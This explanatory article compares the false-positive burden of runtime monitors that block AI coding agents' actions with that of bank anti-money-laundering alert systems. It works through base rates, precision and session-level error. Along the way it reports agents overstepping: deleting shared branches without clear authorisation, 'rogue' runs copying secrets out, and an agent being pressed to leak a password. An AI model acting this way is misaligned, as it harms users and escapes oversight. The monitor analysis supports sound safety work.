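# The cost of false positives in monitors that block AI agent actions

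## What a blocking monitor does and why banks are compared with it

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, changing files and calling other software. A runtime monitor is a second program that checks the agent's actions and can stop one before it runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case involving a programming agent like its own Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a code base where programmers keep separate pieces of work. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted the case from its log of internal incidents and built its monitor to block commands like this. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the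 user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

But if the user did mean the branches on the server, blocking the same command stops work the user wanted. This mistake is a false positive. A single false positive does little harm, but people who work with a monitor that produces many have a reason to loosen its settings or switch it off.

Banks have had a similar problem for decades. They run transaction monitoring, an automated search of customer activity for signs of money laundering, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites an estimate that over 98% of the alerts can be false. Banks' experience with setting thresholds, and with what regulators then demanded of them, is an obvious place to look for lessons about agents. But most money-laundering alerts come after the payment, so a false one takes up an investigator's time, whereas an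 agent monitor blocks an action before it happens and a mistake immediately stops someone's work.

### From a proposed action to a result

The language model inside an agent proposes an action, such as a command with its arguments, and the surrounding software executes it. A check can sit between the proposal and the execution. It can be a set of fixed rules, a sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach), a classifier that judges each action, or a person who approves it. Products combine these so that most actions never reach the slower checks.

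In Claude Code, users and administrators can write rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval, and Anthropic's configuration reference places both ahead of the classifier. Other rules let actions run unchecked. A built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add allow-rules of their own. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, since version control lets the user review them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, goes to the classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the user authorised the action. By design, it treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which is why it blocks the branch deletion.

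The session normally continues after a refusal. The agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and prompts the person. If no person is present, it ends the process.

OpenAI's rival product, Codex, lets an agent work without review as long as it stays within the limits of a sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. To go beyond those limits, for instance to reach a blocked network address, the agent must request approval, and a separate reviewer agent can decide in the user's place. If the reviewer denies the request, it gives its reasons, and the agent must then take a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

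Some monitors run the check earlier. The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It applies fixed rules on matters such as permissions, irreversible steps and sensitive data. It also computes a risk score between 0 and 1, which is used as a signal for escalating the decision to a person or a stronger reviewer.

Until recently, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before running commands or modifying files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the classifier making these decisions instead, and in October it said that most of its other Claude apps would follow. For these users, the classifier now makes most of the mistaken decisions, and they learn of a mistake only when the agent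 asks them or gets stuck.

### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

A bank's process is slower and involves more people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, describes one such system in detail because the government sued the bank partly over the limits it had put on its alerts. From 2004 to 2014, the bank used a commercial program to monitor its transactions. Once a month, the program scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. A second tool searched the same data for suspicious activity using fixed rules. An investigator then reviewed each account that had produced an alert and considered whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which US banks must send to the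 Treasury when they suspect a crime.

The legal test for filing is loose. A bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the banking regulators, publishes the manual for US bank examiners. Under its chapter on these reports, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the investigator passes the findings to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee, and the bank should document the decision whether or not it files. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect.

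Those 30 days start once someone has reviewed the activity and judged it suspicious, not when the alert appears. The FFIEC's reason is that software flags many lawful events as unusual. For example, a customer who sells a house or receives an inheritance will show a large credit unlike anything in the account's history. Under the rules, an alert therefore calls for human judgement and has no legal consequence by itself.

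The bank also does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is a matter for law enforcement. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), as in much of the field, an alert is a true positive if the investigator finds it suspicious and files a report, and a false positive if the investigator dismisses it. In either case, the investigator may be wrong about whether a crime took place. It is similarly hard to judge whether an agent monitor was right to block an action, since only the user knows which branches they meant. But someone can ask the user, whereas a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a report on them.

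By the time any of this happens, the payment has gone through. In the glossary of its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines transaction monitoring as the monitoring of transactions "after their execution". Customers can still suffer later. For example, the FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. But a person has to make that decision, often months after the first alert.

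### Financial checks that act in advance

Banks and brokers also operate controls that block transactions, and these resemble agent monitors more closely. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Statement on AML Screening, Monitoring and Searching 2009* (2009) separates transaction monitoring from real-time screening, which filters payment instructions before the bank executes them. The group's banks argued that regulators should require real-time screening only for sanctions and embargoes, and noted that it interferes with automatic payment processing. Their later statement is a little more open to prevention. It suggests that if a bank's monitoring keeps producing valuable reports about shell companies registered in certain places, the bank could hold payments involving such companies until someone has reviewed them.

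Checking payments in advance is standard for sanctions. The FFIEC manual's chapter *Office of Foreign Assets Control* advises banks to compare funds transfers with the Treasury's sanctions lists before executing them, and to have a procedure for telling a valid match from a false hit. In sanctions law, to "block" a payment means to take the money and hold it in a frozen account. An agent monitor that blocks a command is closer to a bank that "rejects" a payment, which means refusing to process it.

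*ARMS* (2020) describes a type of system for card payments in which a model estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Rules then use this score and other details, such as the amount, to accept the transaction, raise an alert or decline it. The same system can therefore alert or block, depending on its rules. Visa markets its real-time scoring to banks partly by saying that declining fraud upfront spares them lengthy procedures afterwards.

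Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, stockbrokers with direct access to a market must reject orders that exceed preset limits on credit, price or size. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated processes can compound rapidly at high speed, so the check has to come before the order enters the market. The same reasoning would apply to agents. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, distinguishes "hard" blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from "soft" ones, which staff can release after a review if they record their reasons. Claude Code has a similar division. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, and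 a user who wants one of them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Of these three, card fraud detection is probably the most similar to agent monitoring. A card issuer has to estimate from indirect signs whether the cardholder wanted a payment, much as an agent monitor has to estimate whether the user wanted a command. Price limits and sanctions checks rely on a set number or list, so a reviewer can usually settle whether the check was right. Money-laundering controls are also useful for comparison because there is a long public record of how banks tuned them and how regulators judged the results.

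### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Any check that sorts items into two groups has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a hypothetical monitor that examines 1,000 agent actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Monitor allows the action | Monitor blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action (990) | Correct pass, or true negative: 970 | Mistaken block, or false positive: 20 |
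| Harmful action (10) | Miss, or false negative: 2 | Correct block, or true positive: 8 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It is often lower in practice. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), for example, uses a rate of about 1 in 1,000 transactions. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that get through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Some authors instead report recall, the share of harmful items caught, which is 80% here.

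Two further rates describe the mistaken blocks, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the monitor flags or blocks, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. The false discovery rate is the share of all flagged or blocked items that were harmless, here 20 out of 28, or about 71%. Its complement is precision, here 29%. The monitor leaves 98% of harmless items alone, yet most of its blocks are mistakes. This happens because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so blocking even a small fraction of them produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

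The threshold is the risk score at or above which a monitor flags or blocks an action. If the owner raised this monitor's threshold, it might block only 5 harmless actions and 5 harmful ones. The false positive rate would fall to 0.5% and the false discovery rate to 50%, but the miss rate would rise from 20% to 50%. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no visible score to adjust, but its developers can still change the balance between false positives and misses through its instructions. Anthropic, for example, instructs a fast first filter to "err on the side of blocking".

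False positive rates also depend on the unit counted. Anthropic computes its rate over single actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another agent monitor, uses the same term for the share of harmless traces (records of an agent's whole run) that the monitor blocks. A run contains many actions and one block is enough to spoil it, so the second rate is usually higher. If the invented monitor checked 50 harmless actions in a run and its mistakes were independent, it would block at least one of them in about 64% of runs.

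Banks usually use "false positive rate" to mean the false discovery rate. Unit21's *Transaction Monitoring*, a page from a company that sells monitoring software, gives the example of a system that flags ten transactions, nine of them harmless, and so has a "false-positive rate" of 90%. The monitor in the table has a false positive rate of 71% by this definition and 2% by the one Anthropic and *Agent-Sentry* use. A bank that reports 90% therefore doesn't necessarily have a worse monitor than an agent developer that reports 2%.

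## Why most blocks can be mistaken even when the monitor is accurate

The invented monitor in the table above allowed 98% of harmless actions, yet 71% of its blocks were mistakes. For a real monitor, the share of mistaken blocks can be even higher, despite a much lower false positive rate, because harmful actions are probably much rarer than 1 in 100.

### From error rates to the share of correct blocks

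In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, based on 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real cases of agents overstepping. If an agent took 100,000 actions and 100 of them were harmful, the classifier would block 83 of the harmful actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 83% of its blocks would therefore be mistakes.

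The general calculation follows the same steps. Multiply the base rate by the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and the result is the correct blocks as a share of all actions. Multiply the share of harmless actions by the false positive rate, and the result is the mistaken blocks. The share of blocks that are correct (the precision) is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then:

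precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table applies this to 100,000 actions with Anthropic's two error rates and three different base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Harmful actions missed | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 170 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2 | 98% |

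These base rates are assumptions. Anthropic's article does not give a base rate, and the 52 cases cannot be used to estimate one, because Anthropic picked them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. With these error rates, correct and mistaken blocks would be equally common if about 1 action in 210 were harmful.

Dividing the correct blocks by the mistaken ones gives a version of the formula that is easier to reason with:

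odds that a block is correct = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − m) / f]

The second factor is the number by which a block multiplies the odds that an action is harmful. With Anthropic's figures, it is about 208. This makes a block strong evidence by most standards, but if the odds start at 1 to 999, a block raises them to only about 1 to 5.

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly lowers the share of blocks that are mistaken. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 80% of the classifier's blocks would be mistaken even if it missed nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had caught 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled test. Using that figure in the formula lowers the mistaken share only from 83% to 82%, while halving the false positive rate would lower it to 71%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, a fifth of the reported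 rate.

Axelsson made this argument about computer security more than two decades ago in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test's result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem, of which the formula above is a case, to programs that search a network for break-ins. The paper showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits such a program's effectiveness and may have to be lower than any program can achieve.

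### What is known about the base rate

A base rate for agents is hard to measure, since someone would have to judge a large sample of actions, including those that the monitor allowed. The closest thing to a measurement is in OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which gives an "illustrative snapshot" of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer agent, which denied 7.

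These numbers give a rough upper limit on the base rate. At most 7 of the denied actions were harmful. If the reviewer catches about 90% of harmful actions, as it did in OpenAI's test on synthetic cases of overstepping, then at most about 8 of the 720 reviewed actions were harmful, which is about 1.1% of them, or about 1 in 1,300 of all 10,000 actions. The true rate is lower if some denials were mistaken. It could be higher, since the reviewer may miss more in real use than in the test, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent can do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

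The gap between 1.1% and 1 in 1,300 matters for the design of a monitor because the base rate in the formula is the rate among the actions the monitor checks. A sandbox or a list of safe tools removes thousands of harmless actions before the monitor checks them, so harmful actions make up a larger share of the rest. If a monitor had Anthropic's error rates and 1.1% of the actions it checked were harmful, about 3 in 10 of its blocks would be mistaken.

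A second figure from OpenAI covers far more traffic but is harder to interpret. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief, the company spent five months monitoring tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents for signs that a model was pursuing its own aims. About 1,000 runs, or at most about 1 in 10,000, produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No run outside these tests produced an alert of the highest severity. These are alerts rather than confirmed harms, and they might not include clumsy deletions of the kind that Anthropic's classifier is meant to stop. Still, both OpenAI figures make it more likely than not that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a coding agent's actions are harmful.

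Academic tests usually assume much higher rates of misbehavior. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on records of coding agents, some of which turn "rogue" partway through, for example by copying secrets to an outside address. Their best-balanced monitor, a language model that judges each step, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. They calculated that if 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts would be correct. For a monitor built from 847 text-matching rules, which flagged 77.8% of clean runs, the figure was 9%.

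The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in the collection that Felicia and colleagues built. They call it conservative because failure rates on other benchmarks range from 24% to 82%, but researchers design those benchmarks to provoke failures. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, which is still a lot for ordinary office work, about 98% of the same language-model judge's alerts would be false.

Its false positive rate is also uncertain. The 5.6% comes from 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. At the 8.1% base rate, that uncertainty alone means the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. On a second, larger set of runs, the same judge flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and caught only 62% of the rogue ones, which would make about 87% of its alerts false. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because the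 clean runs in the larger set came from templates that happened to be unusually hard for this judge. But a company could have the same trouble if its own harmless work is hard for a monitor to distinguish from rogue behavior.

The same tests also show how misleading a balanced test set can be. A judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini model flagged only 0.9% of the clean runs but missed 12% of the rogue ones. Half of the runs in that test were rogue, and 99% of the judge's alerts were correct. With the same error rates, the formula gives 90% correct alerts at a base rate of 8.1%, and 9% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

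A long record of real alerts has to come from network security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed 115 million alerts that the security team of a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. The researchers could link only about 0.01% of them to successful attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign that Axelsson's problem persists and argues that it is still a main cause of alert fatigue. The 0.01% is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to the precision in the formula, not the base rate.

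Far fewer than 99.99% of those alerts were errors. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and most people would want to hear about those. Another 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as correct alerts, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too.

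Agent monitors raise the same problem of definition, since a user may see a block as a mistake while their security team sees a rule that worked as intended. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved by hand. If the users were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9%, more than twice Anthropic's. But Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those denials may have been correct.

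### From single actions to whole sessions

A monitor that rarely makes a mistake on any one action can still be likely to make one during a long session. If it wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, a session with n checked actions contains at least one mistaken block with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, this probability is 18% for 50 checked actions, 55% for 200 and 87% for 500.

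The same formula allows a rough comparison with the language-model judge in *StepShield*, which flags 5.6% of clean runs. Runs in that collection average 12.7 steps. If the mistakes were independent, 5.6% per run would mean about 0.45% per step, almost the same as the 0.4% for Anthropic's classifier.

Independence between false positives is a strong assumption. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits that apply without it. If the false positive rate is p per action and each session has n actions, the share of sessions with at least one false positive can be as low as p, if all the mistakes fall in the same few sessions, or as high as n times p, if no session has more than one. For 200 actions per session and a rate of 0.4%, the range is 0.4% to 80%.

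*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's website, reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Some of those denials were presumably correct. The 10% figure is well below 55%, but it has several possible explanations because the story doesn't give the number of checked actions per session. If mistakes are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, a session needs only 26 checked actions to reach 10%. That number is plausible for short sessions, since file searches and edits inside the project never reach the classifier, and one Gusto engineer in the story works in bursts of twenty minutes. If the typical session had 200 checked actions instead, then either the false positive rate at Gusto was nearer 0.05% or the mistakes were heavily concentrated in a few sessions.

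An experiment from late 2026 tested whether flags on different calls are independent. In Raghav (2026), *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a server password, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. On each call, before the second agent produced its output, a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) scored it. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe would flag 5% of calls in control episodes where nobody asked for the secret. In episodes where the agent was pressured but never gave in, the probe typically scored 23 calls. If flags were independent, a 5% rate would have produced at least one flag in about 69% of these episodes. The actual share was 59%, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

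The experiment also tests the precision formula, because an exact text search could establish which calls leaked the secret. In the test episodes with one of the two models, 38 of 1,825 calls leaked it, a base rate of 2.1%. The probe caught 82% of these leaks and flagged about 5.5% of the other calls. At those rates, the formula predicts that 24% of the flags should be real leaks, which is what Raghav found. The probe ranked a leaking call above a comparable harmless one 98% of the time, which is excellent by the usual measure of ranking, but three quarters of its flags were still false.

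Mistaken blocks tend to cluster when an agent works on one task at a time, because a monitor that misjudges a command will probably misjudge the slightly different command that the agent tries next. Clustering means that fewer sessions are affected, but each has more mistaken blocks. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 checked actions has 0.8 mistaken blocks on average. If these were spread over 55% of sessions, each affected session would have one or two, but if they all fell in 10% of sessions, each would have eight on average.

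Whether mistaken blocks are independent also affects how often a session ends by mistake. If each action independently has a 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions would reach Claude Code's limit of three denials in a row by accident. But if each of the next two attempts after a mistaken block has a one-in-three chance of being blocked too, one mistaken block in nine would stop the session.

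An owner who wants to limit the number of halted sessions therefore has to set the threshold by counting sessions. In Raghav's experiment, a threshold strict enough to flag about 1 in 20 of the episodes without a leak caught only 26% of the leaking episodes. The threshold also had to be chosen on fresh data. When Raghav chose it on the episodes used to train the probe, it flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes instead of 5%. Gao had a similar result with probes used to detect signs that an agent would obey instructions planted in its data. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one unit and set thresholds at which 10% of units should produce a false alarm. On new tasks, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%.

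Setting such a threshold reliably takes many separate sessions, not just many actions. By Gao's calculation, an owner who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless sessions will be flagged needs at least 59 independent harmless sessions. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299. At 200 actions per session, a log of 10,000 actions covers only 50 sessions, too few for either limit.

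## What the reported bank false positive figures measure

Writers on money laundering often say that 90 to 95% of banks' alerts are false. The figure is a false discovery rate, and most people who quote it took it from someone else. The two best sources, a set of interviews and a survey of large US banks, put the rate in roughly the same range. But both rely on investigators' decisions, so neither can show how many alerts involved a real crime.

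### Where 90 to 95% comes from

The consultancy PwC probably did the most to spread the figure. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for the software vendor DataVisor, attributes it to a PwC report. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on a Columbia University website, gives the same range as an average. PwC later gave a higher range of 90 to 99%, and Microsoft gave 95 to 99% on its cloud business's website. Sudan, in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem*, put it at over 95% and cited a legal journal. According to FF News, the vendor NetGuardians took "more than 90%" from McKinsey, another consultancy. Apart from the university, these sources are all firms that sell software or advice to banks, or people writing for such firms, and their repetition of the figure adds no evidence for it.

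*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) is a more careful attempt to collect the estimates. The SWIFT Institute, the research arm of the payment-messaging network Swift, sponsored the paper. Redhead had worked in HSBC's financial crime team for seven years and was a consultant to firms that sell compliance technology. The paper draws on 63 interviews with people in compliance, technology, regulation and law enforcement, and on published estimates from EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey. The PwC estimate dates from 2010 and may be the one Furst cites.

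Redhead concluded that 70 to 95% of alerts are false and that 2 to 10% lead to a report to the authorities. Interviewees most often estimated that 80 to 90% of alerts are false, and said this share had hardly changed in decades. Two compliance professionals had seen 20 to 30% of alerts lead to a report. These figures are practitioners' estimates rather than counts from bank records, and Redhead calls the data difficult to collate.

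The two ranges do not add up to 100% because some alerts are neither false nor reported. Redhead counts an alert as false if the investigator finds the activity neither unusual nor suspicious. But an investigator can find the activity unusual and, without filing a report, refer it to the team that updates the bank's customer records. If 85% of a bank's alerts are false and 5% lead to a report, the other 10% are in this middle group. Microsoft treats every alert without a report as false, which may partly explain its higher figure.

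Rates also differ between parts of a bank. In the EY survey that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A bank's overall figure therefore depends on its mix of business as well as its software.

### A count from 19 large banks

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives actual totals for 19 of the Institute's member banks, with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. The Institute, an advocacy group for large US banks, undertook the study to support changes to anti-money-laundering rules that it considers outdated. In 2017 the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs.

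Dividing the SARs by the alerts also gives 4%, by coincidence, but this is not quite the share of alerts that led to a report. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, notes in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) that the survey's alerts concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud. This makes the 4% too high, although several alerts can contribute to a single SAR, which has the opposite effect.

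The survey also shows how one bank could report two different false positive rates. Investigators dismiss most alerts at a first review and investigate the rest more fully as cases. At 13 of the banks, an average of 42% of cases ended in a SAR. If 4% of alerts end in a SAR and 42% of cases do, then about 9.5% of alerts become cases. Such a bank could report a false positive rate of about 90% if it counts only the alerts dismissed at the first review, or 96% if it counts every alert that did not end in a SAR.

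Newer official data cover reports but not alerts. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the number of SARs at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Many of these don't come from banks. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.6 million of the 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Academic work doesn't supply a count of alerts either, since the figure of over 98% in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* is a cited estimate. The survey of 2017 activity is old and leaves out small banks, but it still seems to be the best count of alerts at US banks.

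### Why a dismissed alert is not a proven mistake

If an investigator wrongly dismisses an alert, usually nothing reveals the mistake. A monitoring specialist told Redhead that in fraud cases the customer rings the bank, "but launderers don't leave a calling card". The first review is also often hurried. Banks tend to hire new graduates for it, often in cheaper countries, and one former investigator said managers cared about "volume and throughput". Neither Redhead nor the Bank Policy Institute rechecked a sample of dismissed alerts, so any that pointed to real crimes are still counted as false positives in their figures.

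When a bank files a SAR, it rarely learns whether its suspicion was right. According to Redhead, the agencies that receive the reports give banks little feedback and do not usually trace how the reports are used.

Banks also have a reason to file when in doubt. *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (Thomson Reuters, 2023) explains that a bank can face painful penalties for failing to report suspicious activity, but faces no regulatory risk for filing an unnecessary report. In *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* (2018), Baer told a Senate committee that there seemed to be no case of a bank being punished for spurious SARs. Baer was an interested party, as president of the Clearing House Association, which represented large banks. But Redhead also found that banks under pressure from regulators lean towards defensive reporting.

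Wrongly dismissed alerts make the false discovery rate look too high and defensive reports make it look too low, so the two errors can offset each other. Suppose investigators file reports on 50 of 1,000 alerts, which gives a published rate of 95%. If only 25 of those reports concern real crimes, and 30 of the 950 dismissed alerts did too, then 55 alerts were right and the true rate is 94.5%. The published figure would be almost correct, even though the investigators had dismissed more than half of the alerts that pointed to a crime.

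### How much law enforcement uses the reports

The industry's main complaint is that law enforcement ignores most SARs, so even many of the alerts that banks count as correct have little value. Baer testified that law enforcement follows up on fewer than 10% of SARs, and on close to none in some categories, such as structuring (splitting cash into amounts small enough to avoid a report). Baer said officers generally read a SAR only if the bank flags it or a word search connects it to an existing investigation.

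Some law enforcement figures also suggest that few reports are immediately useful. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, in which only 10% of reports were likely to have immediate value for an investigation. Former senior officials interviewed for a 2019 study put the share at 1 to 2%. Redhead describes most such figures as guesses, because agencies rarely keep the necessary records.

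Investigators themselves report much more use. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and about 57% responded. GAO estimated that 72% of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. These include SARs and the reports banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN told GAO that law enforcement had viewed at least 60% of all SARs, and the FBI said it searches every one electronically.

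The 60% and the Bank Policy Institute's 4% can both be correct. The 4% counts only inquiries that reached the bank, but an investigator who finds a suspect's address or account number in the database may not need to contact the bank, so the 4% is a minimum for how often SARs are used. The 60% is closer to a maximum for use by human readers, since an investigator can open a report and find nothing useful in it.

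More recent data suggest that the reports mostly help with investigations already under way. According to FinCEN, in 88.6% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had at least one report on file. Only 11.7% of their investigations started from a report, and about nine in ten of those started from a SAR. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to such reports, but the figure does not show whether the reports helped. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 database users, 91% of those who search the data called it valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show.

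Critics take the same data as proof of failure. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates from past caseloads that about 275 IRS investigations began with a SAR. But the article compares that estimate with all 28.7 million reports, most of which are routine cash reports. The rate for the 4.8 million SARs alone is about 1 investigation per 17,000. This rate still excludes investigations started by the FBI and every other agency, for which FinCEN gives no number.

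SARs therefore look much more useful to an investigator than to a bank. About one in ten new IRS investigations starts from a SAR, but a bank that files one has little reason to expect it to lead to an investigation.

### What alerts and reports cost

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. That is about $150 per alert, or $3,750 per SAR, but the total includes other duties, such as checking the identity of new customers. At 11 banks that GAO studied, reporting suspicious and other activity averaged 28% of compliance costs. If the same share applied to the 19 banks, they would have spent about $42 per alert and $1,050 per SAR. This is a rough estimate, because GAO's sample included very small banks and the 28% also covers cash reports.

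Most of the money is spent on staff. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that handling an alert typically accounts for over 90% of its cost, and producing the alert accounts for the rest. Redhead's global estimate of over $54 billion a year for monitoring and reporting is less reliable, because it multiplies one survey's total for all financial crime compliance by a 30% share from an older European survey.

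The number of hours per SAR is in dispute. FinCEN's estimate is 1.98 hours. It comes from the 2020 notice, which allows, for example, 20 minutes to decide whether a new case merits a SAR and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. In a second survey, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) arrived at 21.41 hours, more than ten times as many. It asked 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets for the yearly working hours of all staff who handle alerts, investigate, write reports or check the results, and divided these by the number of SARs filed. The two estimates cover different parts of the work:

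| Stage of the work | FinCEN: 1.98 hours | Bank Policy Institute: 21.41 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and maintaining the monitoring system | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reviewing alerts | Not counted | Counted |
| Turning alerts into cases | Not counted | Counted |
| Deciding whether a case merits a SAR | Counted | Counted |
| Documenting decisions not to file | Counted | Counted |
| Writing, filing and storing the SAR | Counted | Counted |

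Much of the gap is probably time spent on false alerts. The 2017 survey had 25 alerts for every SAR. If the extra 19.4 hours all went on reviewing those alerts and building cases from them, each alert would take about 47 minutes on average. That is plausible if most take a few minutes and some take many hours.

FinCEN kept its estimate of 1.98 hours. It objects in its *Supporting Statement* that the survey covered only very large banks and did not break the hours down by task. Of those who commented on the estimate, three agreed with it and five disagreed. The Bank Policy Institute and four other trade bodies, which represent community banks, casinos, securities firms and financial technology companies, then protested in a joint letter. SIFMA, the securities firms' association, argues in *Joint Trades to FinCEN* (2024) that a bank cannot file a SAR without first investigating.

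FinCEN's estimate leaves out most of the investigative work, as the trade bodies say and FinCEN itself acknowledged in 2020. But FinCEN is right that 21.41 hours does not apply to every SAR. The Bank Policy Institute left out SARs that concern only fraud, which other departments usually handle. At FinCEN's hourly labor cost of $37.79, the 4.4 million SARs filed in 2022 would cost $327 million at 1.98 hours each and about $3.5 billion at 21.41 hours each. The first figure is too low for the whole process, and the second is probably too high because many filers are smaller or more automated than the surveyed banks.

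### What a high rate means for the threshold

If 95% of a bank's alerts are false, its investigators review 20 alerts for each one they consider worth pursuing. A bank can use this figure to plan staff numbers and compare its own rules. If the same team reviews alerts from two rules, and 1 in 10 alerts from the first leads to a report but only 1 in 500 from the second, the second rule is the obvious one to examine first.

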